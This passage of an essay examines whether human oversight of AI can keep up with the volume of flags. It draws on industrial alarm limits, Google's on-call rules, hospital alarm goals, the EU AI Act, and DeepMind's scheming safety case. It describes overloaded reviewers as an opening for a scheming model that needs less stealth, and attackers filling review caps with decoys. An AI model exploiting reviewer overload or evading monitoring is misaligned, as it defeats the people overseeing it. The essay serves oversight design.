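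When a plant exceeds its alarm-rate targets, engineers first fix the few alarms that go off most often. If the rate stays high, a team reviews every alarm and records why the plant needs it. During a shift, the operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time. A similar time limit might suit the rules that let coding agents run commands without asking for approval.

An average can hide the periods that matter most. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when operators do need them. An AI company whose reviewers comfortably read 50 flagged cases a week would also want to know what happens when a faulty update makes hundreds of agents misbehave in one afternoon.

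There is little evidence that the limits help. According to ABB, another maker of control systems, operators commonly receive more than 2,000 alarms a day, or about 14 every ten minutes, which would put them in a permanent flood. ABB adds that improvement projects can cut the rate by half or more. In a student thesis, Snelgar measured alarms at a site adopting ISA-18.2 and identified changes projected to reduce them by 40 percent. Guy, in another thesis, found that alarms had high priority five to six times as often as the standards recommend. So plants often miss the targets, but these figures don't measure accidents. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* also warns against looking only at the number of alarms.

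Limits on alarm rates can also help plants judge how far to rely on their operators. Plants often count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection against an accident and assign it a probability of failure. In a white paper on the website Digital Refining, a vendor warns that some plants assign an unrealistic probability, especially where alarms exceed the maximum manageable rate. Those plants are treating an overloaded operator as a working safeguard. AI safety planners can make the same mistake if they rely on human review without checking the reviewers' workload.

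### Google's two incidents per shift

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search and Gmail running, take turns being on call for failures. Google's *Being On-Call* sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because each takes six hours on average, including the time to find the cause, repair the damage and write a report. Several alerts with the same cause count as one incident. Google expects a typical day to have no incidents.

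The rules also determine how many people a team needs. Engineers may spend at most a quarter of their time on call, so a single-site team that keeps two engineers on call at all times, in week-long shifts, needs at least eight. Few plans for overseeing AI specify how many people the work requires.

If a team exceeds the limit for, say, three months, its managers must reduce its workload. They can borrow an experienced engineer from elsewhere. In extreme cases, the team can "give back the pager", so that the developers who built the service have to answer its alerts. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, Google redirects excess work to developers until operational work takes no more than half of the engineers' time. This gives developers a reason to build services that send fewer alerts, but most AI advisors have no such arrangement.

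Google also estimates how much attention a new alert will take before letting it page anyone. Its guide *On-Call* recommends testing the alert for about a week without paging the engineer on duty. The team then uses the number of times it went off to predict how much of its "pager budget" the alert will use, and decides whether to accept it. A hospital could do the same by first running a sepsis model without showing its alerts to staff. *On-Call* also notes that if a page takes four hours to handle properly, a 120-hour project to prevent such pages makes up for the time spent on it after preventing 30 of them.

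Overload can also cause more overload. Google describes a hypothetical team with a budget of two incidents per shift that regularly gets five. Its engineers have time to limit the immediate damage but not to fix the causes, so the same faults can set off more alerts. Google also worries about engineers getting too little on-call work, and wants each of them to be on call at least once or twice a quarter to stay in practice.

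Google considers its approach a success but offers no comparison with similar teams that had no limit. Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, reviews its on-call load every month and discusses remedies when the load exceeds its pager budget. After Evernote also limited its alerts to problems that affect users, its engineers reported sleeping more and spending less time on temporary faults, but gave no figures.

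### Hospital alarms without a number

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has had a goal on alarm safety since January 2014, with a second phase from January 2016 (Healthcare Facilities Today, *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*). The current version, in its *National Performance Goals* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires hospitals to identify their most important alarms, partly by considering which ones are unnecessary and add to alarm fatigue. Hospitals must also have written policies on matters such as who may change an alarm's settings or switch it off.

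The goal doesn't set a number of alarms per nurse or a procedure for when nurses can't keep up. A single national number might well be a mistake, since the share of alarms that need action can differ greatly between intensive care and a general ward. But the Joint Commission could require hospitals to set their own numbers. The same document already requires hospitals to measure and set goals for the supply of beds and the flow of patients, and requires leaders to act when the hospital misses them. A hospital can meet the alarm goal without counting its alarms, so compliance doesn't show that nurses have a lighter load.

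### "Necessary support" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet started. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, after this year's amendments they apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

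Those last words are the closest to a capacity requirement, and the July 2026 amendment kept them, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with 120 hours of false alarms to check in a 40-hour week lacks the necessary support. But the next paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities", so it would be hard to derive a specific number from the Act.

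Providers may have an easier way to limit how many flags each reviewer handles. Article 26 also obliges deployers to follow the system's instructions for use. If those instructions set a limit of 50 flags a day per reviewer, deployers would presumably have to comply. But providers have little reason to write such a limit, because it would make the product more expensive to use.

Many deployers do not count flags. An article from IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, says that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies the requirement. A chart can show who the reviewer is, but not how many cases she has each week.

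The European Commission's guidance so far mostly covers questions other than reviewers' workload. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that human involvement doesn't remove a system from that category, so a company can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer. A workload requirement would fit better in guidelines on the duties for high-risk systems, which the Commission planned to develop in 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

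Another place to budget for attention is the questionnaire in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, which should help certain deployers assess how a system affects people's rights. The Commission could include questions about how many flags the deployer expects each week, how long each takes to check, and how many hours reviewers have. For the lenient threshold in the 10,000-case example, the answers would be 517 flags, 10 minutes and 40 hours. Before anyone relied on the system, the deployer would see that the checking takes 86 hours, more than twice the time available. Without such questions, a deployer can lower its threshold and leave the extra checking to overworked reviewers, much as the REPORT Act lets platforms leave it to the police.

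In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to define and document their processes for human oversight, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026). A company could document a process in which one person checks 500 flags a day. Naito criticises both the AI Act and the NIST framework for assuming that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, however much there is.

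Gaube and colleagues count time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight and offer a template for documenting oversight, which could be extended to budget for attention. Their example, for an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, includes the time allocated to reviewing the tool's output. A deployer who recorded that time would only need to compare it with the expected number of flags to see whether it was enough.

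### AI developers' plans

The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the code's Commitment 8, which requires developers to name the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. Measure 8.2 requires "appropriate resources" for those people, including human resources, and senior management must oversee the allocation. This is the closest thing to a staffing duty for the leading AI companies, but "appropriate" could mean five reviewers or 50. The Commission's analysis focuses on how responsibilities are divided, where it sees the greatest need for clarification.

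The companies' own safety frameworks mainly cover dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, tests whether models have reached "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are broadly similar. A company can use a capability threshold to tell when a model needs closer oversight, but it also needs to know when its reviewers have no time left for that oversight.

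The best figures on reviewers' workload come from the companies' accounts of their monitoring. Reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI each receive roughly 50 flagged cases a week, but these counts don't set a limit on how many they can handle. Claude Code's auto mode has fixed limits on blocked actions, which determine when a person gets involved but don't limit how many sessions that person can supervise.

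A safety case that DeepMind published in 2025 shows why the missing numbers matter. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of its reasoning was that ordinary human oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as a top human. If reviewers can't keep up with the AI's output, the AI might need much less stealth.

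Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found that DeepMind had not adequately specified what the oversight consisted of in practice. The case covered "internal deployment" without explaining which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would check its work. It was unclear whether "internal" meant only DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also warned that an AI system can act faster than an employee and produce more output than people can realistically review, and that alert fatigue and time pressure weaken oversight further.

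Software failures can cause severe harm without any stealth. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each check would have finished four in that time. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both cases support the claim that ordinary oversight can fail badly, but neither shows that false alarms had used up anyone's attention.

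The review identifies a gap in DeepMind's argument but doesn't establish that DeepMind's reviewers were overloaded. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and no figures for the model's output or the time available to check it. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating how likely they are to matter. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind. DeepMind might have had a workable review system that it didn't describe, but nobody can judge from the published argument whether that system would still work if the model produced ten times as much.

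The table compares the documents on the four questions. For the AI Act and the NIST framework, it covers only the provisions on human oversight.

| Document | Limit per reviewer | False-alarm cap | Action on overload | Load measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial alarm standards | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes | No, but targets for faulty alarms | Fix the worst alarms, then review all of them | Yes |
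| Google's on-call rules | 2 incidents per 12 hours | No, but alerts must require action | Reduce alerts or move work to developers | Yes |
| Joint Commission's alarm goal | None | None | None | Not required |
| EU AI Act | "Necessary support" | None | None | Not required |
| NIST framework | None | None | None | Not required |
| EU code, Measure 8.2 | "Appropriate resources" | None | None | Not required |
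| DeepMind's safety case | None | None | None | Not reported |

### Limiting what enters review

Naito proposes a cap for institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The basic condition is that the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes must not exceed the reviewers' available time. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, an increase no office could match by hiring examiners. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

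Hiring also delays overload less than one might expect. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling a fixed number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Even permanently cutting the load by 95 percent postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth has a larger effect, so Naito favours limits on submissions.

Under the proposal, a patent office would score each application by features a computer can count, such as claims, pages and references, and would cap the work it admits at what its examiners can handle. People who exceeded the cap would have to wait. The score excludes the application's content because an AI might misjudge it and a human judge would use up the time the cap is meant to save. This exclusion is also the score's main weakness as a safety measure, because a two-page report can describe the worst flaw in a program, and a score based on length can't show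 that the report is urgent.

In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone. Most simulated cases lost that advantage if the cap's effect faded within about six years. Naito presents the cap as a way to gain time, and excludes settings such as a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its own caseload.

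### Routing by the operator's workload

An organisation can also send fewer cases to a person who is busy. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes such a system for a submarine, where a sailor who runs the combat systems would also watch for cyberattacks. The system would estimate the sailor's workload from what the submarine is doing, rather than from sensors attached to the sailor. More than 15 nearby vessels on the tracking display, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as a high load.

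As the load rises, the system handles more low-value alerts itself and shows the sailor only the most suspicious step of each serious alert. If the submarine's communications are open to attack, the threshold for alerting the sailor falls again. The system can also pass doubtful cases to a team on shore when it can communicate safely.

The system could hide a real attack from a sailor who is too busy to notice that anything is missing. Conklin and colleagues therefore require it to keep every hidden alert for later inspection and to make the sailor review some randomly chosen cases. They also leave out certain signals that an attacker could manipulate to make the sailor look busy, which would cause the system to hide more alerts.

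They have not tested the system, and they describe its central assumption, that such signals can predict when people review badly, as a hypothesis. Researchers could test this fairly easily in a hospital by comparing nurses' responses with the number of patients in their care and recent admissions. If the estimate proved no better than the AI's own confidence for deciding what to show, the organisation could leave it out.

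### Naming saturation as a failure

Another proposal treats overload as a failure of the system instead of the reviewer's shortcoming. The Australian government report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of groups of AI agents, alongside agents that evade monitoring. Organisations are more likely to record a failure that has a name, and can make someone responsible for preventing it.

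The term "saturation" needs a numerical threshold to be useful. Control-room engineers can detect an alarm flood automatically because they have agreed that it means more than ten alarms in ten minutes. A company could use the comparison in *SARC* and define saturation as the point at which flags wait longer than the time left to undo the actions they concern.

### When a cap causes a miss

The main objection to capping flags is that it guarantees some misses. If reviewers receive at most 240 flags a week, the 241st may point to a real danger, and after an accident the organisation would find it hard to defend having decided in advance not to look at it.

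But reviewers with an overloaded queue also miss dangers, and no one chooses which ones. Naito points out that when reviewers have more work than time, either some items go unread or each gets a less thorough check, and the institution learns only about the errors it catches. Patent offices provide some evidence. When examiners get promotions that leave them fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. In the 10,000-case example, a reviewer who took the flags in random order found only about half as many dangers in 40 hours as one who started with the most suspicious. If reviewers also tire, as in the models that produce an inverted U, extra flags can reduce the number of dangers they catch.

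This reply works only if the AI can rank its flags better than chance. If it can't, the cap discards dangers as arbitrarily as an overloaded reviewer does, although it may still prevent fatigue. Managers can also use a cap as an excuse not to hire. A second reviewer would bring the capacity in the example to 480 of the 517 flags, and a manager who prefers a cap of 240 should have to explain why catching the extra dangers isn't worth the salary. An attacker who learned of the cap could fill it with decoys.

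The alarm standards and Google's rules avoid much of the objection, because neither requires anyone to ignore the eleventh alarm or the third incident. An organisation that exceeds the limit must deal with whatever is causing the alarms or incidents. A company with too many flags from its coding agents could similarly give up some of the agents' work rather than some of its oversight, by running fewer agents or blocking their riskier actions by default until reviewers have time for all the flags.

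A hospital can't reduce the number of sick patients in the same way, and police can't choose how much abuse people report. If they have to leave some flags unread, they can at least keep them and check a random sample. In the 10,000-case example, five extra hours a week would let staff check 30 of the 277 unread flags and find a missed danger about once every six weeks.
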